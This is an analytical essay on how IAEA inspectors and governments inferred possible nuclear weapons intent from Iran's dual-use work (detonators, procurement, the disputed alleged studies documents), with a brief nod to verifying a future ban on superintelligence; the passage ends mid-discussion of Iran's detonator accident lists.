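# Inferring weapons intent from dual-use nuclear activity, and what carries over to superintelligence

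## What nuclear inspectors verify and where purpose comes in

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, or "the Agency") in Vienna inspects nuclear programmes. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), most states have renounced nuclear weapons and agreed to let the Agency check that their nuclear material stays in peaceful use. This is hard partly because much nuclear work is dual-use, meaning that it has both permitted and prohibited uses. An enrichment plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for a bomb. Turning that material into a usable explosive device is a separate job called weaponization, and parts of it resemble work that oil companies and ordinary armies do.

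Some nuclear weapon designs need fast-acting detonators, but oil and gas crews also use detonators of this kind to set off charges deep in a well, because they are less likely than ordinary ones to go off by accident. Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 2008 that it had developed such detonators for civil and conventional military purposes. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2011), a report on Iran to the Agency's 35-state Board of Governors, the IAEA accepted that non-nuclear applications exist, "albeit few", but said that Iran had not explained its own need for the detonators and called the work a matter of concern. The Agency had to work out what Iran wanted the detonators for, and examining them more closely would not have helped much with that.

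Verifying a ban on superintelligence (AI that would greatly outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks) would pose a similar problem, because the chips that might train it also train ordinary commercial models. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) uses nuclear inspection as a case study for AI agreements in general. One similarity it identifies is the need to verify nationwide inventories of dual-use items.

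### What the treaty forbids

The United States, the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union and over 50 other countries signed the NPT on 1 July 1968, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008). Three of the treaty's articles matter here.

Under Article II, every party except the five recognized nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) may not manufacture nuclear weapons "or other nuclear explosive devices", obtain them in any other way, or ask for or accept help in making them. The words about other devices rule out a defence that governments took seriously in the 1960s, that a nuclear explosive was for digging canals or mines. South Africa, then outside the treaty, began work on explosives for this purpose. Article II makes no exception for good motives because an explosive built for excavation could also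 destroy a city. Purpose therefore matters only for work done before a device exists.

Article IV protects much of that earlier work. All parties have an "inalienable right" to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, as long as they comply with Articles I and II (Article I forbids the nuclear-weapon states to pass weapons on or help others make them). The same enrichment plant can therefore be protected in one country and part of a breach in another.

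Article III requires each non-nuclear-weapon party to accept Agency safeguards, the accounting, inspection and analysis by which the Agency checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. According to a declassified history by the U.S. State Department, the Soviet ambassador, Roshchin, proposed a compromise text in September 1967 under which safeguards were meant to prevent the "diversion of nuclear energy from peaceful uses" to explosive devices, and that idea survived into the treaty. Inspectors therefore have a narrower scope than the treaty's ban, because Article III applies safeguards to nuclear material and a state can do a good deal of weaponization work without any. Governments still dispute how far the Agency may look into such work.

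### What counts as "manufacture"

The treaty does not define "manufacture". William Foster, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, made the fullest early attempt to define it when he testified before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 10 July 1968, nine days after the signing. Asked which nuclear activities Article II prohibited, Foster supplied a written statement repeating what US negotiators had already told other governments. *Iran's Nuclear Program* (Kerr 2009) reprints the statement in full.

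Foster declined to define the term because the United States thought a comprehensive definition impossible, since too much would depend on the facts of each case. He said instead that facts indicating that an activity's purpose was to acquire a nuclear explosive device "would tend to show non-compliance". His examples were building an experimental or prototype device and producing components "which could only have relevance" to one. Foster also listed activities that the United States would not regard as violations in themselves. These included enriching uranium and stockpiling fissionable material for a peaceful programme, as long as both were under safeguards. The list also included plutonium-fuelled power reactors, fast breeder reactors and even research on plutonium metal.

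The two examples are easy cases, since a part that fits only a bomb leaves little doubt about its purpose. Under the sentence about purpose, an activity with an innocent use, like the detonator work, can also count against a state if other facts show what the activity was for. But "tend to show" is the language of evidence, and Foster did not say how much evidence would be enough. He added that placing an activity under safeguards would help allay suspicion but would not settle whether the activity complied with the treaty.

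In 2005 the State Department built on this. Its report on arms control compliance, which the New Paradigms Forum's *Dumbing-Down Iranian Compliance Analysis* quotes, held that the ban on manufacture "reaches more than simply the final assembly" of a device, and that purpose is an important factor in judging compliance. The department listed signs that could point to a breach:

- undeclared nuclear facilities
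- purchasing that does not fit a civil programme, for instance through front companies or with false statements about the end use
- more security than a civil site needs
- safeguards violations that look wilful rather than careless
- a programme that makes little sense for peaceful purposes and a great deal of sense for weapons

On that basis it concluded that Iran was violating Article II.

Most of these signs have other possible explanations. A government that fears air strikes will bury and guard a civil plant, and one under sanctions may buy pumps through a front company whatever it wants them for. The last item on the list is better evidence because it requires the analyst to compare the civil and military explanations, rather than just note that the facts are consistent with a weapons program.

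There is also a legal objection. Article II forbids making and acquiring nuclear weapons, and a state that enriches uranium under safeguards while thinking about a bomb has arguably done neither. Kerr notes that not all experts accept that a state's apparent intentions can establish a violation. The obvious reply is that a ban that applied only at final assembly would come too late to be useful. I don't think the treaty text settles the question, and no tribunal has settled it. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026) points out that the NPT has no mechanism for determining that a party has violated it. Foster's test therefore remains one influential government's reading of the treaty.

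### Declarations and accounts

Inspectors spend most of their effort on an easier question, which is whether all the nuclear material is where the state says it is. Each non-nuclear-weapon party concludes a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the Agency, nearly always based on a model the Board approved in 1971. The state declares its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it. Inspectors then visit, take measurements and samples, and compare each plant's layout with the design information the state submitted. Between visits, they rely on cameras and seals.

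The accounting works much as it would in a warehouse. At intervals the operator takes stock and calculates the "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the start of the period, X is everything that came in, Y is everything that went out, and PE is the physical inventory at the end. With perfect measurements and no losses, the result would be zero. Instruments have errors and some material always sticks in the pipework, so inspectors test whether the figure is larger than those causes can explain.

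Inspectors also need a threshold for how much missing material is a concern. They use the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of a given material that might be enough to make one nuclear explosive device, allowing for losses in processing. The Agency plans its inspections to have a good chance of detecting that a significant quantity is missing before a state could turn it into a weapon.

A discrepancy far smaller than a significant quantity can still matter. In August 2011 inspectors measured the natural uranium metal and process waste stored at a laboratory in Tehran and found 19.8 kg less than the 270.7 kg the operator had declared, a gap of about 7%. The material came from conversion experiments Iran carried out between 1995 and 2002, so a discrepancy there could mean that Iran had done other work it had not declared. When another discrepancy emerged in 2022, in material Iran had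 moved from the same laboratory to a conversion plant, US ambassador Laura Holgate asked whether some metal remained unaccounted for and "to what purpose was that metal put?"

For nuclear material, the safeguards system can avoid Holgate's second question. The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) defines diversion under a comprehensive agreement as removing nuclear material from peaceful activities for use in nuclear explosives "or for purposes unknown". An inspector who finds that material has left peaceful use does not have to prove that it went into a bomb. It is enough that the state cannot show where it went. No comparable rule exists for detonators or computer models, which states have no general duty to declare. This is a large part of why judgements about weaponization are much more contentious than judgements about uranium.

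The accounts depend on an unbroken record. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Agency has done almost no safeguards work in Iran since the United States and Israel attacked the country on 28 February 2026. The Agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, has said that it has lost "continuity of knowledge" of declared material at every declared facility there. A stocktake after such a gap can show what is present but not, by itself, what happened during the gap.

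### Correct, but complete?

A state can accurately account for the nuclear material it declares and still leave out an entire building. The Agency therefore distinguishes the correctness of a declaration, meaning that declared material has not been diverted, from its completeness, meaning that the country has no undeclared nuclear activity. The Board has repeatedly confirmed since at least 1992 that comprehensive agreements authorize and require the Agency to verify both.

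Under a comprehensive agreement alone, inspectors have limited means to carry out their duty because they mostly see the places that the state has chosen to declare. The director general can call for a "special inspection" elsewhere, but this may need the Board's approval, which becomes less likely the weaker the site's link to nuclear material. Baker found that the older system, designed around declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones.

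The Additional Protocol was the main remedy. The Board approved the model text in 1997, and states can choose whether to sign. A state that signs must tell the Agency about much more than its stocks of material, including uranium mines, the manufacture of certain equipment such as centrifuge parts, exports of specialized items, and research on the nuclear fuel cycle even where it involves no nuclear material. Inspectors also get wider access at short notice, so they can follow up an inconsistency without first having to persuade the Board. Baker counts no known major failures for comprehensive agreements combined with the protocol. This is somewhat encouraging, but the count would not include a secret plant that nobody ever found.

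Iran illustrates the difference. It applied the protocol from December 2003 to February 2006, and again from 2016 to February 2021. In November 2011, when Iran was not applying it, the IAEA could still verify that Iran had not diverted its declared material, but could not give credible assurance that Iran had no undeclared material or activities. The IAEA therefore could not conclude that all nuclear material in the country was in peaceful use.

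Even under the protocol, the only research a state must declare concerns making, using and reprocessing nuclear fuel. It does not have to declare weaponization research, such as work on detonators.

### Routes and indicators

The Agency relies on analysis for anything undeclared. Its analysts work backwards from a finished weapon to map which material a state could use, how it could produce that material, and what it would then have to do to make a device. For each step they list indicators, which are observable facts that are more likely if a prohibited programme exists than if it does not, such as a purchase, a building, a publication or a trace of uranium in a dust sample. They then compare the list with everything they know about the country, including its own declarations, satellite images and intelligence from other governments.

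The 2011 report on Iran is a worked example. Iran was enriching uranium, and the IAEA saw no indicators that Iran was currently considering reprocessing spent fuel to extract plutonium, so the analysts concentrated on the uranium route. Their headings run from how the work was managed and what Iran had tried to buy, through nuclear material and metal components, to detonators, explosive tests and the fitting of a new payload to a missile.

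How much an indicator should count depends on what else could produce it. One way to express this is the likelihood ratio:

L = P(evidence if there is a weapons programme) ÷ P(evidence if there is not)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of states with a weapons programme develop fast detonators, and that 30% of otherwise similar states without one do too. The ratio is 3, so finding the detonators triples the odds of a programme. Odds of 1 to 20 would become 3 to 20, and a programme would still be the less likely explanation. A component with no use outside a bomb would have a far higher ratio. The Agency grades indicators as strong, medium or weak on much the same principle, according to how specific each is to the nuclear process, but it does not publish such numbers.

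Several weak indicators can add up to a strong case, but only if they are independent. Ten documents from one source may all be wrong for the same reason. This is presumably why the IAEA specified in 2011 that its information came from more than ten member states, its own work and Iran itself, and that the information was consistent in technical content, the people and organizations involved, and timing.

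### What a state can do, has done and has decided

People arguing about nuclear programmes often conflate what a state can do, what it has done and what its leaders have decided. Each requires different evidence, and outsiders can be more confident about some than others.

A state's capability consists of its plants, material and trained people, and inspectors with access can measure a good deal of it. Most of it is also lawful. Everything on Foster's list of permitted activities adds to capability, and several states that enrich uranium on a large scale are not widely suspected of wanting a bomb.

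Activity is work that somebody actually carried out. The US intelligence community's 2024 threat assessment, which the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* quotes, was a statement of this type: Iran was not then undertaking the "key nuclear weapons-development activities necessary to produce a testable nuclear device". That sentence leaves open how quickly Iran could have started, and whether anyone in Tehran wanted to. (The 2026 assessment does not address Iran's weapons activities at all.)

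A decision is the hardest of the three to observe, because it may exist only in a few people's heads or in a document that no inspector will see. Weapons-related activity doesn't prove that a decision has been made. US intelligence agencies judged in 2007 that Iranian military bodies had worked "under government direction to develop nuclear weapons" until the autumn of 2003. In official statements since then, the US has consistently said that Iran has not decided to build a weapon. The two judgements are compatible, since a government can pay for weapons research to keep the option open.

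The IAEA reports on activities but does not make a formal finding of intent. In 2011 it described some of Iran's past work as "relevant to the development of a nuclear explosive device". Some of these activities also had civilian uses, while others were specific to nuclear weapons. "Relevant to" describes what the work would be useful for, though a reader may well infer a motive, particularly from the activities with no other use.

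The Board has not made a finding about Iran's intent either. In September 2005 it found Iran in non-compliance for failing to meet obligations under its safeguards agreement, and referred to a resulting "absence of confidence" that the programme was exclusively peaceful. In June 2025 it found Iran in non-compliance again, for failing to cooperate fully with an investigation into undeclared nuclear material, and cited the director general's inability to give assurance that the programme was peaceful. Governments that wanted a verdict on Iran's intent have had to reach their own, as the State Department did in 2005.

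## Iran: inferring a programme from organizations, purchases and documents

The Agency's suspicions about Iran began with uranium. In 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran had by then been working on enrichment for more than a decade, according to Christopher Hobbs, a proliferation researcher at King's College London. Over the next two years inspectors confirmed that Iran had used undeclared nuclear material in experiments at unreported sites, going back to the late 1970s. Iran also admitted that organizations linked to its Ministry of Defence had helped with some of this work, and that it had dealt with a clandestine network selling nuclear technology. None of this showed that anyone in Iran was working on a weapon, because hiding enrichment breaches safeguards whatever the uranium is for.

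The evidence about weapons came mostly from other governments. According to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2007), US intelligence officials showed the Agency printed copies of what they said were internal Iranian papers in July 2005. The Agency called them the "alleged studies documentation". The papers covered a uranium conversion project (called "green salt" after the compound it was meant to produce), tests with high explosives, and the redesign of a missile's nose section to hold a new payload.

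In August 2007 Iran and the IAEA agreed on a plan for settling the open questions. That November the IAEA still could not say what the "original underlying nature" of parts of the programme had been, partly because enrichment is dual-use. By February 2008 it had closed six items, leaving the alleged studies and some related matters unresolved. That spring it showed Iran much of the material on the alleged studies, and in May Iran replied with 117 pages dismissing the allegations as forgery. After August 2008 Iran stopped discussing the subject in any substantive way.

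The Agency kept collecting information but did not publish it at length until November 2011, in a 14-page annex to its report on Iran. Its June 2011 report had listed seven suspected activities without any detail, as Andrea Berger and Malcolm Chalmers of the London think tank RUSI pointed out in *Iran's Nuclear Ambitions* (2011). They also noted that Western governments had known most of the annex's contents for years. The annex therefore gave a fuller account of the case but only partly strengthened it. Berger and Chalmers suggested that the change in tone was partly due to the new director general, Yukiya Amano, and Hobbs also saw a change of approach under him.

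### From the Physics Research Centre to SPND

Many of the projects in the annex had other possible uses, so it mattered who ran them. A university that models explosions and a company that buys radiation detectors may be unrelated. But if one office in the defence ministry directs both and gives them numbers in a common plan, they probably serve a common purpose.

The IAEA reported in 2011 that, according to information from member states, Iran first organized the work through the Physics Research Centre. Iran confirmed that it had set up the centre in 1989 at Lavisan-Shian, a site in Tehran, but described its purpose as defensive, saying that it was meant to prepare for nuclear attacks and accidents and to give the defence ministry scientific advice. A government could reasonably want this, and the people doing it would need to know something about nuclear weapons. Iran said that the centre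 stopped this work in 1998. Iran cleared the entire site in late 2003 and early 2004, and said it did so to return the land to the municipality.

The same governments said that by the late 1990s or early 2000s Iran had consolidated the centre's activities under the AMAD Plan. Mohsen Fakhrizadeh was the plan's executive officer, and an "Orchid Office" handled its business. Most of the work seems to have taken place in 2002 and 2003.

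Then it stopped "rather abruptly". In late 2003 senior officials issued what the Agency called a "halt order", apparently because they were worried about events in Iraq, which the United States had invaded that March. Staff stayed on to write up what their projects had achieved. Afterwards Iran cleaned or disposed of equipment and workplaces so that little would remain to identify the work. The clean-up is hard to interpret, because a government that had given up on a weapon would want to remove the traces as much as one that meant to resume. Writing up the results fits better with keeping the option open, although engineers usually file reports when a project ends. (Some such records may be in the archive that Israel seized in 2018.)

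US intelligence agencies also dated the halt to late 2003, reportedly after intercepting communications in which Iranian officials complained about it. Gareth Porter, a journalist who argues that the main documents are forgeries, thinks the officials were complaining because they had lost an argument about whether to start a weapons programme. In October 2003 Iran decided to cooperate more closely with the Agency and to convince Britain, France and Germany that it would not have nuclear weapons. At about the same time, its Supreme Leader declared that Islam forbade them. The published descriptions of the intercepts are too vague to rule out Porter's interpretation. The cleaning of workplaces is harder to reconcile with it, but the Agency's account of the cleaning also came from unnamed governments.

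Fakhrizadeh kept the leading role afterwards. He first ran a body called SADAT, which had at least seven research centres. The centres worked openly on conventional military subjects, some with possible nuclear applications, and used university laboratories and students. In mid-2008 he became head of Malek Ashtar University of Technology in Tehran. A member state told the Agency that he moved next door in February 2011 to lead the Organization of Defensive Innovation and Research (SPND, from its Farsi initials).

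Fakhrizadeh's career does not prove that the programme continued, because a ministry that closes a secret project will probably give its manager similar work. Iran would probably have kept the same staff whether it had resumed the programme, was hedging (acquiring the ability to build a weapon quickly without deciding to build one), or had moved them to other defence work. The US State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2025), issued with new sanctions, called SPND the "direct successor" to Iran's pre-2004 nuclear weapon programme. That may well be right about where SPND came from, but it does not establish how much of the old work SPND took over.

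Iran answered questions about these bodies in 2015, as part of an agreed effort to resolve the outstanding issues. It denied that there had been any coordinated programme to develop a nuclear explosive device, and specifically that the AMAD Plan and the Orchid Office had been part of one. But according to the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015), Iran confirmed "a significant proportion" of the Agency's information about the organizational structures. The Agency did not publish which parts Iran had confirmed, so outsiders cannot tell whether the admissions went much beyond the Physics Research Centre.

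The Agency concluded that before the end of 2003 Iran had a structure "suitable for the coordination" of work relevant to a nuclear explosive device, and that the activities after 2003 were not part of a coordinated effort. The words "suitable" and "relevant" do not specify what the structure or the work was for.

### The link between the uranium and the missile

Two projects in the alleged studies documentation mattered most when taken together. Project 5 included the green salt work, and the Agency assessed that it was meant to supply uranium for an undisclosed enrichment programme. Project 111 was the redesign of the payload chamber of the Shahab 3, an Iranian ballistic missile.

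Uranium conversion and missile modification each have a plausible innocent explanation on their own, since countries with civil nuclear programmes convert uranium and armies modify missiles to carry new conventional warheads. But according to the Agency's reading of the documents, Iran would have turned enriched uranium into metal for use in the new warhead. Conventional munitions that contain uranium use depleted uranium, which is left over from enrichment, so a plan to put enriched uranium in a missile warhead is very hard to explain without a nuclear weapon.

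In May 2008 the Agency could not demonstrate this connection to Iran. It later saw documents that, in its view, established it. How much they should count depends heavily on whether they are genuine, which a small calculation with invented numbers can show. Suppose that if Iran had a weapons programme, there was a 50% chance that a document linking the two projects would reach the Agency. If Iran had no programme, a genuine document of this kind would hardly exist, so almost the only way for one to turn up would be forgery. Call the chance of that *f*. The likelihood ratio is then roughly:

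L = 0.5 ÷ f

The document multiplies the odds of a programme by 50 if *f* is 1%, but only doubles them if *f* is 25%. A linking document is what a competent forger would want to produce, so it would be a mistake to assume that *f* is tiny just because the document is incriminating.

Porter attacked the link on these grounds before the 2011 report appeared. One of the papers was a May 2003 letter from an engineering firm to a company called Kimia Maadan about an order for an industrial control computer. Iran accepted that the letter was real, but the Agency's copy, which came from a member state, also had handwritten notes referring to the leadership of the missile project. Iran's ambassador to the Agency, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, said that Iran had shown inspectors the original in January 2008 and that it had no such notes, according to Common Dreams' *IAEA Conceals Evidence Iran Documents Were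 Forged* (2009).

A clean original doesn't prove that the notes were forged, because somebody in the programme could have written on a photocopy. But anyone with a copy of a routine business letter could have added them, so the notes are poor evidence of a link. Porter also found it odd that, in another letter, the uranium project asked the missile project for a "technical opinion" on equipment for a conversion plant, a subject missile engineers would know little about. This seems a fair point. However, the Agency already had both letters by early 2008, before it claimed to have established the connection. It never described the later documents in enough detail for outsiders to test them.

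### Purchases and hidden buyers

The Agency's second group of indicators concerned goods and services that people associated with the AMAD Plan had tried to buy. The Agency had uncovered some of these attempts itself and learned of the rest from other sources. It acknowledged that the goods and services also had civilian uses.

| What the buyers sought | Use in weapons work | Examples of other uses |
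|---|---|---|
| Fast electronic switches and spark gaps | Firing detonators | Lasers, medical devices that break up kidney stones |
| High-speed cameras | Recording experiments | Industrial research, testing conventional munitions |
| Neutron sources | Calibrating measuring equipment | Oil exploration, starting reactors |
| Radiation detectors | Working with nuclear material | Hospitals, civil nuclear plants |
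| Courses on neutron calculations and shock waves | Modelling a nuclear device | Reactor physics, conventional explosives research |

In 2005 a member state told the Agency that Iranian representatives had asked an institute in a nuclear-weapon state for such training courses in 1997. Iran replied in 2008 that nothing supported this claim.

Several member states said that Iran had made purchases through ostensibly private companies that concealed what the purchases were for. Their main example was Kimia Maadan, which they described as a cover for the AMAD Plan's chemical engineering work. But the company had also helped the civilian Atomic Energy Organization of Iran with its purchasing, so even an inspector who had identified it as a front would not have known whether a particular order was for the military or the civil programme.

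When the Agency raised the subject again in 2015, Iran confirmed that it had enquired about a specific high-speed camera, but said that the camera was for a conventional purpose and that Iran had never bought it. Iran again denied that a company the Agency had named had tried to acquire high-speed switches. The camera enquiry is weak evidence of weapons intent, but Iran's confirmation shows that some of the Agency's procurement information was accurate. The Agency had no information about any purchases or attempted purchases after 2007 that were relevant to a nuclear device.

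Concealment would be a more useful indicator if Iran had been free to buy openly. Iran told the Agency that sanctions had made it difficult for its atomic energy organization to obtain equipment. In 2015 the Agency acknowledged the difficulty, and said that the purchases through unconnected companies were mainly for the nuclear fuel cycle. In terms of likelihood ratios, suppose that 95% of states with a weapons programme hide their buyers, and that only 10% of states without one do so when they can buy freely. Discovering a hidden buyer would then multiply the odds of a programme by 9.5. If sanctions raise the second figure to 80%, the ratio falls to about 1.2 and the discovery means very little. (These numbers are also invented.)

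This excuse has limits. The Security Council did not impose sanctions on Iran until December 2006, three years after the AMAD Plan stopped, although US sanctions and other countries' export controls had restricted Iran's purchases long before. Sanctions also explain why a buyer would mislead suppliers better than why Iran would mislead inspectors. A state with an innocent use for a camera could usually show the Agency the laboratory where it meant to put it. It might refuse if the laboratory did secret conventional military work. In 2008, Iran gave this as a reason for its reluctance.

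### The alleged studies documentation and the forgery charge

The documents ran to more than a thousand pages and included letters, reports, presentation slides, videos and engineering drawings. Some were the routine correspondence one would expect from a working organization. The Agency met several times with the state that had supplied them to ask about its forensic checks and underlying sources. The Agency considered forgery unlikely because of the volume and technical complexity of the material. An intelligence official who had examined it said much the same to the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, adding that the files contained a great deal of experimental data that would be extremely difficult to fake.

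This argument has some force, but it assumes a forger with the resources of an ordinary person rather than an intelligence service. A government that badly wanted to persuade the world could pay engineers to work on the forgery for a year. It could also mix a few false papers into a genuine set, which would take much less work and make most of the collection look right.

Iran's 117-page reply of May 2008 concentrated on defects in the documents' form and format. Iran confirmed some names of people, places and organizations, but maintained that the allegations rested on "forged" documents and "fabricated" data. It argued that electronic files are easy to manipulate, and complained that it had been allowed to see the files but not to have copies, which it said it needed to prove the forgery. International Business Times' *Iran dismisses bomb studies intelligence as forged* quotes a letter in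 which Soltanieh wrote that the United States had not handed over originals because it had no authentic ones.

At a meeting in Tehran that month, Iranian officials conceded that the information behind the Agency's assessment of the missile payload would, if true, amount to a programme to develop a nuclear weapon. After that, the dispute about the payload was largely about whether the documents were genuine.

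The complaint about form had some basis. The news agency IPS observed that the papers lacked security markings, and that the Agency had relied on format in 2003 when it exposed the forged letters about uranium from Niger. But the best papers for comparison would have been in Iran's own defence files. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2008) lists several tests the Agency proposed at meetings in Tehran in August 2008. The Agency asked Iran to mark which parts were accurate and which were invented, to provide the originals of the Kimia Maadan letters and contracts, and to let inspectors meet people named in the papers and visit three workshops. Iran had done none of this when the Agency reported in mid-September.

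Inspectors visited two of the workshops in October 2015 and saw videos of all three. They verified that these were the workshops described in the documents, with matching features and capabilities. This check could have failed, so the match is some evidence that the documents are genuine. But a forger who knew Iranian industry well could have chosen real workshops, and the visits did not establish what the workshops had made.

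Porter's strongest argument was about the shape of the missile's nose. The drawings in the collection showed the simple cone of the original Shahab 3, but in August 2004 Iran tested a missile with a new nose shape. Michael Elleman, a missile specialist whom Porter consulted, estimated that Iran had introduced the new design two to five years before the test, so in 2002 at the latest. Porter argued that it would have made little sense for a secret team to spend 2003 fitting a nuclear payload into a missile that the military was replacing, but that an outsider forging the papers before the test would not have known about the change.

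Olli Heinonen, who ran the Agency's safeguards department until 2010, told Porter that the team might have worked separately from the main missile programme, or might have received its orders before the design changed. Porter replied that the team was not isolated, because another paper in the collection was a letter of March 2003 in which Fakhrizadeh asked the missile manufacturer for data. He added that the earliest redesign papers also dated from March 2003, after the change. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Excerpts from Internal IAEA Document on Alleged Iranian Nuclear Weaponization* (2009) quotes an internal Agency draft that put the formal start of the warhead programme in early 2002, which could be before the design changed. Military projects do sometimes continue with an outdated specification, but neither side has fully explained the drawings.

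The green salt papers also contained technical mistakes, which Iranian officials quickly spotted. Heinonen acknowledged "technical inconsistencies", and in 2015 the Agency described the process as technically flawed and worse than what Iran's declared programme already had. Porter argued that Iran's civilian experts would not have made such mistakes, and took them as a sign of forgery. But the company named on the work had experience only in processing ore, and an inexperienced contractor would also make mistakes, so the flaws are weak evidence either way.

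Some of the other doubts were weaker. In 2007 an official told a reporter that the data were all in English, which seemed strange for an Iranian project. But Porter, who had every reason to use this point, described the missile drawings as entirely in Farsi, and in 2011 the Agency mentioned another document in Farsi.

Nobody outside a few governments knows for certain how the papers left Iran. Intelligence officials told the Institute for Science and International Security that German intelligence had recruited an Iranian who passed the papers to his wife shortly before his arrest, and that she fled to Turkey and gave them to the United States. In Middle East Eye's *Guess who credits the Mossad with producing the 'laptop documents?'*, Porter cites a German source and writes that German intelligence received the papers from the Mujahedeen-e Khalq, an exiled opposition group. He argues that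 the group was passing on Israeli material. The two accounts conflict, and both depend on unnamed people.

The Agency's own staff disagreed about the papers. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the director general, said the questions the papers raised were of "serious concern" (*Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the IAEA Board*, 2008). He wrote in his memoirs that "No one knew if any of this was real", according to *History of Key Document in IAEA Probe Suggests Israeli Forgery* (Global Issues, 2014). The two statements are consistent, since a document may deserve an answer even if there is only a moderate chance that it is genuine. Porter objected that the Agency had shifted the burden of proof onto Iran by demanding answers. It had, to some extent, but only Iran had access to the people and files that could settle the matter.

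### How independent were the sources?

The Agency's case in 2011 rested on more than the alleged studies documentation. More than ten other member states had supplied information, including procurement and financial records, details of people's foreign travel, and health and safety papers. The Agency also had satellite images, scientific publications and its own inspection results, and it had interviewed a leading figure in the clandestine supply network and a foreign weapons expert who had worked in Iran.

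The Agency called its sources independent, and the strength of its evidence depends heavily on whether they were. If three governments each provide evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, together they multiply the odds of a programme by 27 if each learned of it separately, but by only 3 if all are repeating a report from a fourth government. Jeffrey Lewis's blog made this point briefly in 2008 by attaching an "echo chamber warning" to news that several intelligence agencies had corroborated the documents (Arms Control Wonk (2008)).

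Outsiders can't fully check for this, because the Agency did not name the states or say where they got their information, but there are signs of overlap. Berger and Chalmers attributed the similarities between the annex and the 2007 US intelligence estimate to common sources. The Agency stated that most of the details of work under the AMAD Plan came from the alleged studies documentation, which a single state had supplied. Matching names and dates would be unsurprising if other governments had seen the same papers, or if a forger had started from a list of real Iranian officials.

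The evidence that the Agency gathered itself or obtained from Iran is least open to this objection. Iran confirmed that the Physics Research Centre existed and that it had enquired about the camera. The Agency verified through three separate routes, including the expert himself, that the foreign weapons expert had been in Iran from about 1996 to about 2002, though ostensibly for a civilian project. These facts make it much more likely that Iranian military bodies were interested in relevant technology. They do not show that Project 5 was supplying uranium for Project 111, a claim for which the Agency cited only documents it had been shown.

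The sourcing was thinner still for the years after 2003, as the journalist Barbara Slavin (2011) noted. The allegation that Iran had modelled a nuclear device in 2008 and 2009 came from two unnamed states. The claim that Iran had begun a four-year programme in about 2006 on a component for starting the chain reaction came from only one. ElBaradei recalled receiving a two-page paper about a four-year programme of this kind directly from Israel in 2009. According to Robert Kelley, a former Agency inspector cited by Global Issues, ElBaradei did not find it credible because it had no chain of custody, identifiable source or official markings. The Agency included the claim in 2011 with the caution that such work "may have continued", and acknowledged that it understood the period after 2003 less well than the years before.

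## Iran: research with weapons uses and the test of innocent explanations

The rest of the 2011 annex dealt with the research itself: computer models, detonators, explosives experiments and the design of a missile payload. In 2008, ElBaradei told the Board that Iran maintained the alleged studies "either relate to conventional weapons only, or are fabricated" (*Introductory Statement by IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei*). The Agency had to test these two answers in different ways. It could check a claimed innocent purpose, such as a detonator's use in an oil well, by asking about the oil well. If Iran said the work had never happened, the Agency had to judge whether the evidence was genuine.

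Iran tended to give the first answer when the research had many other uses and the second when it had few or none. It also had to answer some questions before seeing the evidence. The Agency had shared technical information on all the allegations since 2005, but it was not allowed to show Iran the documents on explosives and on the missile until February 2008.

### Models with ordinary uses

Nuclear engineers model how neutrons move through materials in order to design and run reactors, and armies model explosions to design armour-piercing shells. Both kinds of calculation can also help in designing a nuclear explosive. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) therefore searched a decade of scientific literature and found papers on neutrons by researchers at two Iranian universities, and other Iranian papers on explosives. It acknowledged in 2011 that such studies commonly have these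 ordinary uses. We would expect them from any country with a reactor programme and an arms industry, so by themselves they are very weak evidence of a nuclear weapons programme.

Iran explained in October 2014 that the neutron papers came from the work of one named researcher, who had written a doctoral thesis on the subject. In April 2015 it showed the Agency the thesis. This answer was useful because inspectors could compare the thesis with the papers. But the Agency also noticed that the published papers shared some text and parameters with the secret weapons studies that member states had told it about. The same person may have worked on both, or somebody may have copied published Iranian work into a forgery to make it look authentic. The Agency reported the similarity without choosing between these explanations. One way to tell them apart would be to check whether the secret studies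 contain correct details that Iranian researchers published only after the Agency had received its copies.

Iran's answer about the explosives models was less useful. In August 2015 it said the models had conventional military applications and were not relevant to the IAEA's concern. At later meetings it said it could not discuss them because of those applications. A government might say this whether it was secretly working on an artillery shell or a nuclear bomb. In its 2015 assessment, the IAEA accepted that some of the modelling applied to conventional explosive devices.

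### The detonators and the accident lists

Iran never denied that it had developed fast-acting detonators. In 2008 it gave the Agency a paper on them that two Iranian researchers had presented at a conference in Iran in 2005. The researchers presented a similar paper at an international conference later in 2005. Presenting the work publicly counts slightly against a secret purpose, although the researchers had ties to Malek Ashtar University, which Fakhrizadeh later ran, and to a military industrial group. Iran also supplied a foreign document about a civilian use in which several detonators fire together. The Agency already accepted that such a use existed, and the document did not show that Iran had one.

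In May 2014 Iran said that its Ministry of Defence had decided in December 2000 to develop safer detonators, to prevent accidents with conventional explosives. An industrial group connected to the ministry did preliminary work, and further work that began in 2002 succeeded. This explanation seems sensible, and the Agency could check it. If accidents had prompted the work, they should have happened before the decision and involved detonators.

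Iran listed five accidents, but the Agency found that they did not fit the dates and were unrelated to the detonator programme. On 15 October 2015, the last day the agreed timetable allowed for such exchanges, Iran provided a table of six more. All six were explosive accidents that Iran dated to the right period, but at least one did not appear to involve a detonator.

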